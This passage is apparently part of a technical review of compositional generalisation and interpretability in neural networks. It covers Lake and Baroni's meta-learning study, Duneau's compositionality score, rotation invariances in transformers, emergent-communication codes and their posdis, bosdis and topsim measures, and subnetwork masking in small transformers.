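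Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated language. In the usual kind of training, a word keeps the same meaning throughout, but here it might name a coloured circle in one puzzle and be an instruction to repeat something in the next. In each puzzle, the network received some worked examples and had to respond to new instructions in the same language. Because meanings changed between puzzles, it had to infer what each word did from the examples and combine the results. Researchers call this meta-learning because the system is practising how to learn. The transformer was a standard design with about 1.4 million parameters and no added symbolic machinery or hand-designed internal representations. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test.

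Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same test, in a language the network had not been trained on. "Dax", "wif" and "lug" stood for red, green and blue circles. "Fep" meant that the circle before it appeared three times. "Blicket" alternated its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" was green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. Instructions could combine these words, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" was blue, green, red, green. The test had 14 study examples and 10 new instructions to answer.

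People got 80.7% of the new instructions right. The network got 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers from the probabilities it assigned, and 100% when they took its most likely answers. On instructions that called for longer outputs than any in the examples, people got 72.5% and the network's sampled answers got 77.8%. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, so they may overstate how well the method usually does.

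The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, partly because Lake and Baroni included human-style mistakes among the training answers about as often as people made them. A symbolic model, with explicit rules and the same tendencies to error, predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. Since two systems with very different insides can produce much the same behaviour, we can't tell from the answers alone which kind of system produced them.

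Lake and Baroni also applied a simpler version of the method, repeatedly swapping the meanings of words during training, to SCAN and COGS. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for the same type of transformer with and without this swapping.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
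| COGS, familiar sentence structures | 6.08% | 0.87% |

An ordinary transformer, then, can solve the splits that earlier networks had failed. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on the SCAN split that requires longer outputs and on the three types of COGS item with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new puzzle is of the same general kind as the practice puzzles, even if its instructions differ from its worked examples, but that meta-learning alone isn't enough for a new kind of puzzle. Pruthi and colleagues' transformers similarly depended on practice.

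The study partly supplies the account of development that Chalmers said was missing, since it describes a kind of experience that makes an ordinary network systematic. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that people need years of education to master systematic reasoning in fields such as mathematics and programming. Practice may therefore explain part of human systematicity too, although children don't learn from 100,000 artificial languages.

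In 2023, Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, then a leading language model. Such models have improved greatly since then, but their successes are hard to use as evidence in this debate because their training data is largely unknown.

The small transformer is better evidence in that respect, because Lake and Baroni controlled everything it learned from. It shows that a network can behave systematically without anyone building separable parts into it. Training may have created such parts anyway. The scores don't show whether it did, and researchers have since traced a readable circuit in a small transformer that does a related task.

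## The view that the two properties are separate and meet under a shared decomposition

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a system needs reusable internal parts to recombine familiar pieces dependably, and Chalmers disagreed. A third view defines the two properties independently, then asks what a model gains from having both. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, gives the most explicit version. Compositional generalisation is about which answers a model gives, and compositional interpretability is about how it arrives at them. Each is useful alone, but they are more useful together, provided that the same decomposition, meaning the same choice of parts and rules, accounts for both.

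### Behaving as if built from parts

Duneau's examples are short stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." A model reads the story and answers yes or no when asked whether someone is in a certain place. The full definitions use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, but the main ideas can be stated with only a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
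|---|---|
| Σ_L | All the valid stories in a language L |
| G | The stock of parts and rules, such as the word "Alice" and the rule that joins a subject to a verb |
| S_G | Everything that one can build from that stock, including fragments such as "to the park" |
| e | The syntax, which analyses each story into its parts and their arrangement |
| g | An assignment of values to the parts, and through them to everything in S_G |
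| M | The model, which takes each story to an answer |
| ∇ | The correct answers |

A compositional model gives the same answers as a process with two stages, in which e analyses the story and g works out the answer from the values of the parts. Duneau writes this as

M = e ; g

where the semicolon means "followed by". The second stage has to respect the way the parts combine, so the value of a whole must be what results from combining the values of its pieces. It must also give a value to "to the park", although that phrase isn't a story and has no correct answer. As long as the parts are words, this excludes the enormous dictionary of whole sentences that Hupkes and colleagues described.

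It doesn't exclude every trivial case, such as a g that gives everything the same value. One can also make an awkward language compositional by adding parts. "Green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometre range" pick out the same things, but Mary may believe that grass is green and have no opinion about nanometres. If the two phrases have the same value, the two sentences about Mary's beliefs must also have the same value, even though one is true and the other false. Adding a separate part for "green as Mary understands it" solves the problem but makes the vocabulary much larger. Duneau accepts that being compositional is only as interesting as the syntax behind it.

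Duneau distinguishes two ways a model can satisfy the equation. It is syntactically compositional if someone can specify g, so that studying e and g amounts to studying the model. It is semantically compositional if a suitable g exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Semantic compositionality depends only on the function from stories to answers, so a neural network, a lookup table and a person who labels every story by hand could all satisfy it.

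### Generalising as agreement with the task

To define generalisation, Duneau assumes that the task itself is semantically compositional relative to some syntax, e_∇. The compositional closure Σ\* of the training stories Σ contains every story that one can build from the parts and rules found in Σ. If the training stories include "Alice moved to the park" and "Bill went to the kitchen", the closure includes "Bill moved to the park".

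A model compositionally generalises if agreeing with ∇ on all of Σ ensures that it also agrees with ∇ on all of Σ\*. If the training stories use every part and rule in the language, Σ\* is the whole language. A model that fits the training stories and generalises then answers everything in the language correctly, so we can conclude without looking inside it that it must also be semantically compositional.

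Duneau also suggests an inference in the other direction. If a model is semantically compositional relative to the task's own syntax, then correct answers on the training set should be enough to prove that it is correct on the closure. This inference seems incomplete, because the training set must also determine the value of each part. Suppose the task is to add the price of a drink to the price of a snack, and training consists of two orders, tea and cake for 5 and coffee and a bun for 7. The true prices are 2 for tea, 3 for cake, 4 for coffee and 3 for a bun. A model that has learned 1, 4, 2 and 5 instead uses the right rule and gets both training orders right, but it gives 6 for tea and a bun, which should cost 5.

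### Putting a number on it

Few models fit even their training data perfectly, so Duneau replaces exact agreement with a comparison of accuracies. Let A be the training stories, B the held-out stories, and acc the share of correct answers. For a yes-or-no task, the compositionality factor and the compositionality score are

CFACT(A, B) = max(0, acc_A − acc_B)

CSCORE(A, B) = (1 − 2 · CFACT(A, B)) · acc_A

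The factor is the drop in accuracy from training stories to held-out ones, or zero if accuracy goes up, so a lower factor is better. The score is the training accuracy, reduced according to the size of the drop. The 2 is there because guessing gets half of the answers right. A model that falls from perfect accuracy to guessing has a factor of 0.5 and a score of zero.

For example, a model that gets 95% of the training stories right and 75% of the held-out ones has a factor of 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20 and a score of (1 − 0.40) × 0.95 = 0.57. The table compares it with three other possible models.

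| Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model in the second row does no better than the first on new stories and worse on old ones, but its score is much higher. A model that guesses every answer also scores higher than one that has memorised the training set and guesses the rest. The score mostly rewards similar performance on old and new stories, so held-out accuracy is also needed to judge how well a model answers new questions.

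The choice of B determines which aspect of compositionality the score measures. Duneau adapts the five tests of Hupkes and colleagues, so B might contain recombined stories for systematicity, longer ones for productivity or reworded ones for substitutivity. For overgeneralisation, the experimenter trains the model on wrong answers to some of the stories, then checks whether it still answers those stories correctly. Duneau's strict version of localism is the same as syntactic compositionality, so a model built from word-sized components has it automatically. Duneau uses the score to compare small models of this kind.

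A score of 0.57 is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on the base set A, and Duneau admits that the choice of base set is arbitrary. One could use Hadley's levels to grade how demanding a given choice is. A held-out story may also be new only in its wording, just as some of Pruthi and colleagues' function chains computed something already covered in training. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026), which analyses the COGS benchmark, adds that accuracy doesn't show which distinctions in the training data a learner has to identify to get a held-out case right.

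The formula doesn't refer to mechanisms either, so the score can't replace the careful studies of internal mechanisms that Vegner and colleagues want as support for claims about behaviour.

### What makes a model readable

Suppose that people understand the stories through a syntax e\*, whose parts mean something to them. Duneau defines a model as compositionally interpretable if it is syntactically compositional relative to e\*. A researcher can then take a fragment such as "to the park" and compare how the model processes it with what the phrase means.

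Semantic compositionality would not be enough here. A lookup table of whole stories might give all the right answers, and a researcher could describe those answers perfectly in terms of people, verbs and places, but the description would not explain why the table produces them. Duneau's formal definition doesn't quite exclude this case, because it requires only that M agree with e ; g for some g that a researcher has specified. Duneau therefore tries to explain only models that actually carry out e and then g.

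The idea comes from Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI). They draw a model as a diagram in which each wire carries a variable and each box is a process that turns some variables into others. One of their examples predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, these determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is.

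The diagram alone doesn't make the model interpretable, since its wires and boxes might mean nothing to anyone. Tull and colleagues treat an interpretation as additional information. An abstract interpretation labels the wires and boxes. For example, it might label one wire "sprinkler" and one box "average rainfall for the season". A concrete interpretation also labels the values, so that 0 on the sprinkler wire means "off" and 1 means "on". A value's meaning depends on its wire, since 0.5 might be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. The model is compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has a label.

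The labels also have to be true. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition as a requirement that two ways of labelling a part agree, one based on its place in the structure and the other on what it does. Both are needed because a researcher who relies only on the structure might give a part a misleading name, while behaviour alone shows what the model does but not how.

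Decision trees meet this definition easily. Tull and colleagues describe one that predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a day. It first tests whether the day is within 400 days of the start of 2011. For days in that period, it then tests whether the day is within the first 100. For later days, it tests whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. Each of the four routes ends in a different prediction. The tests are easy to understand, and the model reaches its prediction by following the branches.

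A linear model also qualifies. It computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where each x is a known quantity, each weight w is the strength of that quantity's association with y, and b is a fixed adjustment. People usually call such models interpretable only if few of the weights differ from zero. Tull and colleagues regard size as a separate matter and would accept an enormous tree as long as each of its questions made sense, though a person might need software to follow it. That is a fairly generous idea of understanding.

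The labels depend on the setting as well as the formula. If the same linear formula is in the middle of a neural network and takes unnamed activations as inputs, it has no labels. One can still draw the whole network as a diagram, but usually only the input words or pixels and the output answers mean anything to people. The analyst also chooses how finely to divide the network, so a box could be a single unit, a whole layer, or the entire network.

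Tull and colleagues doubt that researchers will be able to label trained networks after the fact. They argue that there is no particular reason for a network to use human concepts, and that some training methods make it less likely to store a concept in one place. Dropout, for example, switches off units at random during training, so relying on any single unit is risky. This second argument applies only to labels for single units, not to labels for patterns across many units. In Smolensky's tensor products, for example, no single unit represents John, but anyone who knows the role vectors can identify John from the pattern across units.

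### Why the decomposition has to be the same

A made-up task shows what can go wrong when the two decompositions differ. A model has to name sixteen objects, each combining one of four colours (red, yellow, green and blue) with one of four shapes (circle, triangle, square and star). Training covers twelve of them and leaves out the red triangle, the yellow star, the green circle and the blue square. Every colour and every shape appears in three of the training objects.

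A model could give each object a catalogue number from 1 to 16 and then look up the name under that number. If all sixteen entries happen to be correct, perhaps because someone copied them from a better model, it names the four new objects correctly and so generalises relative to a decomposition into colours and shapes. It is also perfectly readable, but relative to a different decomposition, into catalogue numbers and entries.

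If a model stores a separate entry for each object, someone who has read the entries for the red star and the blue triangle has learned nothing about the entry for the red triangle. If the model instead works out the colour word and the shape word separately, that person can learn what it does with all sixteen objects by checking four colours, four shapes and the rule that joins them. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, they would check 200 parts and the rule instead of 10,000 entries.

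This is why Duneau wants both properties to hold relative to the same syntax, with e_∇ = e\*. What people learn by reading the parts then also applies to untested combinations. This condition is demanding for natural language. Duneau thinks English is probably not quite compositional under any sensible grammar, and that question answering in general isn't either, because the answers often depend on context. The experiments therefore use a restricted set of stories and questions that require no background knowledge.

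### Three networks

Three networks that could perform the colour-and-shape task show how a network can have one of the two properties without the other. Each first turns the object into two numbers.

Network A keeps the factors separate. Its first unit holds the colour (1 for red, 2 for yellow, 3 for green and 4 for blue), and its second holds the shape (1 for circle, 2 for triangle, 3 for square and 4 for star). The next layer turns the first number into a colour word and the second into a shape word. Because each word depends only on its own number, the network names a red triangle correctly.

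Network B is Network A with a scrambling step. Its first unit holds the sum of A's colour and shape numbers, and its second holds the colour number minus the shape number. The next layer undoes this by taking half the sum of its two inputs to recover the colour number and half their difference to recover the shape number. The rest of the network is the same as in A, so B gives the same output as A for every input.

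| Object | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red star | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Yellow square | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Green triangle | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

B's first unit has the same value for four objects that have no colour or shape in common. The colours and shapes were numbered arbitrarily, so "colour number plus shape number" doesn't correspond to any concept people have.

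Network C has the same two clean numbers as A, but passes them to a table that lists the twelve pairs from training, and outputs "red circle" for any pair not in the table. It names all twelve training objects correctly and all four new ones incorrectly. A probe could read the colour of a red triangle perfectly from C's activations, even though C would output the wrong name.

| Network | Names the four new objects | Readable if the parts are single units | Readable if the analyst may regroup the parts |
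|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes, if the table counts as a part | Yes, if the table counts as a part |

C needs the qualification because no set of colour words and shape words produces its answers. Its correct names for the red star and the green triangle would require it to call the red triangle a red triangle, and it doesn't. So C isn't compositionally interpretable in Duneau's sense relative to the task's own decomposition. But one can also treat the table as a part, with "look up the pair" as the rule of combination. Each part of C then has a plain meaning, and the network is compositionally interpretable by the definition of Tull and colleagues. Someone who read C this way could predict all its mistakes.

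### How far the verdict on B depends on the analyst

B may look contrived, but real networks permit the same kind of scrambling. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a short derivation. Part of a transformer layer computes

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is a list of activations, W_in and W_out are grids of weights, and σ is a nonlinear step between them. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the list of activations without changing its length, and let Qᵀ be the matrix that reverses it. Now replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ, and W_out with Q W_out. The layer computes

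Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x) = Q F(x)

Qᵀ cancels Q before the nonlinear step, so that step receives exactly the same numbers as before. The result is rotated, and the next layer can treat it in the same way. B's sums and differences are such a rotation, apart from a change of scale.

*QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, puts this trick to practical use. It relies on a theorem of Ashkboos and colleagues that one can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks without changing its output. The theorem applies to models that rescale their activations by dividing by their overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average, which a rotation can change. Inside an attention head, according to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), one can transform the values by any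 invertible matrix, not just a rotation, as long as the next set of weights undoes it. The attention output therefore determines only the product of the weights that produce the values and the weights that follow, not each set separately.

So a transformer can have infinitely many equivalents that differ as A and B do, and no test of their answers could tell them apart. If interpretability depended on single units at these points in the network, a researcher could destroy it with a rotation that doesn't change what the network does. That seems a good reason not to insist on single units there. Single units are a more natural choice at the nonlinear step itself, where a researcher usually can't rotate the activations without changing the network's answers.

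If the analyst may regroup B's units, B is as readable as A. Half the sum of the units is the colour, and half their difference is the shape. B's next layer computes both quantities, so the analyst hasn't imposed them. Gauderis and colleagues would call this regrouping a refinement, which divides a model into different parts without changing its function. They illustrate the idea with a model that classifies animals and their colours. The two mechanisms look entangled in the original diagram, and a better division separates them. They also note that the boundaries between a network's layers need not match the steps that people would find meaningful.

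But regrouping also needs limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any deep network if nothing restricts how the network encodes the algorithm's variables. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. An analyst with that much freedom could find colour and shape almost anywhere, because the mapping would be computing them instead of the network.

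A common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, which are weighted sums of the activations. B meets this restriction, since half a sum and half a difference are both linear. But suppose another network stored the sixteen objects as sixteen points in no particular order, and its next layer sorted them out. Its answers would also be identical to A's, but it would count as unreadable under the linear rule.

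Researchers disagree about whether mappings should be restricted to linear ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear mappings too permissive, while others find the restriction to linear mappings needlessly strict. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly nonlinear codes. But as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that encoded a causally important variable this way, so the restriction may work well enough in practice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case, and weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity when there is no good reason to expect linear codes.

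Gauderis and colleagues add a requirement about the explanation itself. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. "It works out the colour and the shape separately" is behaviourally faithful to the catalogue model, even though that model doesn't work them out separately. The same explanation is explanatorily faithful to B once the analyst has said where the colour and the shape are. The description of each part must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, because a label like "a mathematical function" is true of every part of any network. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they prefer the shortest. For B, this means adding one sum and one difference to the description. The analyst knows which ones to add because the scrambling was deliberate,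 but with a trained network someone has to find them first.

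## Does generalising to new combinations require compositional internals?

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, any network that dependably recombines familiar pieces has reusable parts inside it, even if nobody has found them. This is hard to check in an ordinary network, where the parts could be spread over thousands of activations. Some researchers have made the search easier by splitting the system in two and connecting the halves only through a short string of symbols. The second half gets all its information about the input from that string, which people can read.

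### Networks that invent a code

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, survey experiments of this kind. A sender network receives an input and produces a message, and a receiver network uses the message to complete a task. The symbols start with no meaning, and the networks learn only from how well the receiver does the task. The resulting codes often work well but make little sense to people. In one game, a pair of networks learned to tell photographs of different objects apart, but they did almost as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random visual noise, so their symbols weren't names for the objects.

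*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler game. Each object has two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, and each attribute has between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender describes an object in a fixed-length message, and the receiver has to identify the value of every attribute from that message. The networks train on 90% of the possible objects and are tested on the rest. For example, they might train on blue triangles and red circles, then be tested on a blue circle.

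Both networks were recurrent, and they handled new objects almost perfectly if there were enough possible objects. With two attributes of ten values each, they got none of the new objects right, but with a hundred values each, many pairs of networks got more than 98% right. The amount of training data was only part of the reason. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of objects at 10,000 but increased the number of values per attribute, each value appeared with a smaller share of its possible partners, and accuracy on new objects fell from 92.7% with 100 values to 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200.

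### Scoring a code by hand

A code seems compositional if each symbol stands for one thing, whatever symbols surround it. Chaabouni and colleagues used three measures of this.

Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high if each position in the message is about a single attribute, as in "red triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. The formula is

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

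where L is the length of the message and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. H(sⱼ), the entropy, measures how unpredictable that symbol is. I(sⱼ; a), the mutual information, measures how much the symbol reveals about attribute a. For each position, a₁ is the attribute it reveals most about and a₂ is the runner-up.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, ignores order, so "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" count as the same message. It uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in each position with the count of each symbol in the message, and averages over the vocabulary.

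Topographic similarity, or topsim, is older and less specific. It measures how consistently objects that differ in more attributes also have messages that differ more. The score is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the number of attributes that differ and the number of edits needed to turn one message into the other.

All three can be worked out by hand for a world of four objects. Here are three possible codes for it.

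| Object | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa | rc |
| Red square | ab | ab | rs |
| Blue circle | ba | bb | cb |
| Blue square | bb | ba | sb |
| **Posdis** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **Bosdis** | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| **Topsim** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In Code A, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Each letter has an entropy of one bit and carries one bit of information about its own attribute and none about the other, so each position scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

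The first letter of Code B also gives the colour and scores 1. The second letter is "a" for the red circle and the blue square and "b" for the other two objects. On its own, it gives no information about colour or shape, so the position scores (0 − 0)/1 = 0, and the average is 0.5. The two letters together still identify every object. Topsim is negative because objects with nothing in common, such as the red circle and the blue square, have messages that differ in only one letter, while the messages for the two circles differ in both.

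Code C has one letter for each colour and shape, but puts the colour first for red objects and last for blue ones. Most people would call it compositional, since French similarly places some adjectives before the noun and others after it. It scores the maximum of 1 on bosdis but 0.33 on posdis. A code that scores low on one measure may therefore still have a structure which that measure doesn't capture.

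### Low scores and good generalisation

Chaabouni and colleagues trained networks in 141 settings that differed in the number of attributes and values, message length and vocabulary size. Accuracy on new objects correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures in only four settings. In the setting they examined most closely, objects had two attributes of 100 values each, and messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects in that setting, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.4 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64.

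One code with over 99% accuracy and a posdis of 0.70 was regular enough for the researchers to work out. A perfectly tidy code would have needed only two symbols, one for each attribute. This code mostly used its third symbol for the first attribute and its second symbol for the second. To find out what each position did, the researchers shuffled the symbols in some positions across messages and gave the results to the trained receiver.

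| What the receiver got | First attribute right | Second attribute right |
|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1% | 3% |
| Only position 2 intact | 1% | 68% |
| Only position 3 intact | 89% | 1% |
| Only position 1 shuffled | 89% | 69% |

Position 1 was almost useless alone, but the receiver needed it for full accuracy. The sender used only 96 different symbols in position 2 and 98 in position 3, although each attribute had 100 values, so some symbols were ambiguous. Position 1 helped the receiver work out which value was meant.

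Another code also exceeded 99% accuracy, with a posdis of 0.05. Shuffling any one of its positions reduced the receiver's accuracy on either attribute to between 15% and 31%, and no position was much use by itself. Chaabouni and colleagues found that the order of the symbols mattered but could not otherwise explain how the code worked.

In the setting they studied most closely, no code with a high score did badly on new objects. But across all their settings, 90% of codes with a posdis above 0.5 got more than 80% of new objects right, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim, so a high topsim plainly doesn't guarantee generalisation. They call positional structure sufficient for generalisation but not necessary, though "sufficient" seems a little strong when one in ten codes with a high posdis is an exception.

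### Matching the code to the task

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, removed chance from the experiment by writing the codes themselves and training only the receiver. Their objects had two attributes with 31 values each. The plain code stated the two values. The entangled code stated

m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31
m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31

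where i₁ and i₂ are the values and "mod 31" means that the counting wraps round every 31 steps. An object with values 3 and 5 becomes 29 and 8. Apart from the wrapping, this is the scrambling in Network B from the colour-and-shape example. Over the full set of objects, neither symbol reveals anything about either attribute on its own, so posdis is zero.

The receivers then learned one of two tasks. The table gives their accuracy on the fifth of objects that training left out.

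| Code | Task: report the two values | Task: report the difference and the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97% | 6% |
| Entangled | 8% | 97% |

A second type of recurrent network gave nearly the same results. On a third task, which required other weighted sums of the two values, both codes led to 0%. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional code has no special advantage independent of the task, and suggest that the field's interest in compositionality may reflect a human bias.

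The results in the table also fit Duneau's view that the decomposition has to suit the task. Both 97% scores come from a code with one symbol for each answer the receiver had to give. If the parts are sums and differences, only the entangled code is perfectly compositional. Accuracy fell below 10% whenever the code and the task had different parts, so the results don't show that a network can generalise without suitable parts.

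The badly tangled codes in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments probably worked because each sender and receiver trained together, so a pair could settle on any tangle that its own receiver could undo. Their retraining experiment fits this explanation. They kept the senders of successful pairs fixed and trained new receivers from scratch. A less tangled code mattered much more for these new receivers than for the original ones. Among new receivers of the original design, posdis had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new objects. Receivers of other designs showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

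### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, objected that testing on a random tenth of the objects is too easy. Every value has appeared with dozens of partners in training, so the test resembles SCAN's random split more than its "jump" split. They kept the 100-value game but made the value 0 rare. It appeared in only three training pairs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the hard test was all the other pairs containing 0.

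They compared the original networks with a design that had done well on SCAN. It uses attention and gives each symbol two representations, one for computing attention and one for producing the output. They ran each design 20 times.

| | Original networks | SCAN-style networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new pairs | 91% | 98% |
| New pairs containing 0 | 0% | 42% |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |
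| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |

No run with low posdis and topsim scores passed the hard test, while many runs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had said. When the receiver failed in a given position, it replaced 0 with the same wrong value every time, so accuracy tended to be close to zero, a half or one, depending on how many positions the sender and receiver had mastered.

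The harder test is an improvement, but its results are weak evidence that a tidy code is necessary, because the two designs differ in much more than their codes. When Auersperger and Pecina gave the original receiver a regular code they had written themselves, it still got only 44% of the hard pairs right, while the new receiver got all of them. The original design would probably have done poorly in the game whatever code its sender used. A stronger test would compare networks of the same design, all able to pass the test, that differ only in their codes.

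### Later tests

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, argues that the usual measures detect regularity rather than compositionality. Human languages have synonyms, ambiguous words, flexible word order and forms such as "went", which expresses both an action and a tense. These features lower the scores but don't stop people from combining words. In the experiments, which Conklin first published with Kenny Smith in 2023, networks used codes to communicate 15,625 simple subject-verb-object sentences. They got about 97.5% of ordinary new sentences right and between 73% and 82% on a harder split, even though their average score on posdis, one of the usual measures, was at most 0.24. More regular codes generalised better early in training, but this link faded once the codes were regular enough for the task.

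Conklin takes this as evidence that compositional codes reliably emerge. But the argument can't settle whether generalisation requires compositionality, because Conklin uses generalisation as the sign that a code is compositional. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, a 2024 review, similarly attributes the missing correlation in Chaabouni and colleagues' results to a flaw in topsim. That flaw can't be the whole explanation, because posdis and bosdis also showed no general correlation with accuracy.

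Some codes may have a structure that networks can use and people can't see. In *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, Perkins (2021) took a code that joined one word per attribute, then mixed the letters of each message together by a fixed mathematical rule. The mixed code scored low on standard measures of compositionality, and people who tried to extend a small version of it to new objects were right 4% of the time. Most networks took about twice as long to learn the mixed code as the original, but more than 20 times as long to learn a code with an arbitrary message for every object. Perkins measured how quickly the networks learned their training examples, not how they did on new ones, so this is only indirect evidence about generalisation.

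Other studies find that structure helps. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2023), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, taught recurrent networks and GPT-3.5, an early large language model, ten artificial languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment. Some of the languages were much more systematic than others. Like human learners, the networks and GPT-3.5 made up more systematic labels for new scenes when the language was more systematic. But an unsystematic language has no correct label for a new scene, so its learners could hardly have labelled new scenes systematically.

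*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) provides a better test, because the same design produced both tidy and untidy codes. The networks took simulated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing as input, and the receiver had to identify which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. Across 80 runs, codes with a posdis above 0.4 led to 79.3% accuracy on new combinations of the two properties, only a few points above the 75.9% for the others. The correlation between posdis and accuracy was 0.43.

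Codes with low compositionality scores can therefore support good generalisation when each value has appeared in many combinations. For values that are rare in training, all the successes so far have had fairly high scores, but they all come from a single design. *CtD* (2026) describes networks that first learn a codebook of parts and then combine them, and that reach perfect accuracy and perfect compositionality on some datasets. Building in the parts is evidently one good way to achieve generalisation, though these results don't show that it is the only way.

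These experiments also leave the receiver unexamined, however tangled the message is. A receiver that names the colour and shape of a new object has recovered both from the message, possibly using reusable steps of its own. In van Gelder's terms, the code would then be functionally compositional without being concatenative. The experiments count against the idea that the parts must be separately present in the representation, but not against the idea that the system as a whole needs reusable parts.

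### Searching inside a transformer

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked inside a single network instead. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences, so they knew exactly which sentence structures the training data contained. Some learned to translate the sentences into Japanese, and others to parse them into logical formulas, as in COGS.

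In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. The tests moved these phrases to two other places.

| Held-out pattern | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase on the indirect object | The child gave the pen on the table to Liam. | The friend gave the girl in the room a hat. |
| Phrase on the subject | The child broke a cup on the table. | The friend in the room broke a cup. |

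The networks got nearly all of the ordinary test sentences right, about half of the indirect-object sentences, and almost none of the subject sentences.

Kumon and Yanaka suspected that part of each network could do better than the whole. To find such a part, they left the trained weights as they were and learned a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The mask minimises

average error of f(x; φ × z) + λ × (number of weights kept)

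where f is the network, x is a sentence, φ is the list of trained weights and z is the mask, with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. λ sets the price of keeping a weight. The search used one part of the held-out sentences, and the accuracies below come from the other part. They are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Held-out pattern | Whole network | Subnetwork |
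|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The subnetworks kept between half and about 70% of the weights in each layer, and still got at least 94% of ordinary sentences right. Removing the other weights made the networks hardly any worse at the old patterns and much better at the new ones, apparently because those weights had been interfering with generalisation.

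These figures don't measure compositional generalisation in the usual sense, because the search for the mask used examples of the pattern that training had held out. The 91.4% shows that the trained weights contain a good solution, but the 47.0% suggests that the network often didn't use it by itself. The mask may also have learned the pattern instead of finding it in the network. Kumon and Yanaka rely on earlier work showing that masks of this kind can learn little on their own. The poor result for parsing subject sentences offers some support, because a mask that could learn any pattern should have scored above 12.4%. Fitting masks to untrained networks would be a more direct check.

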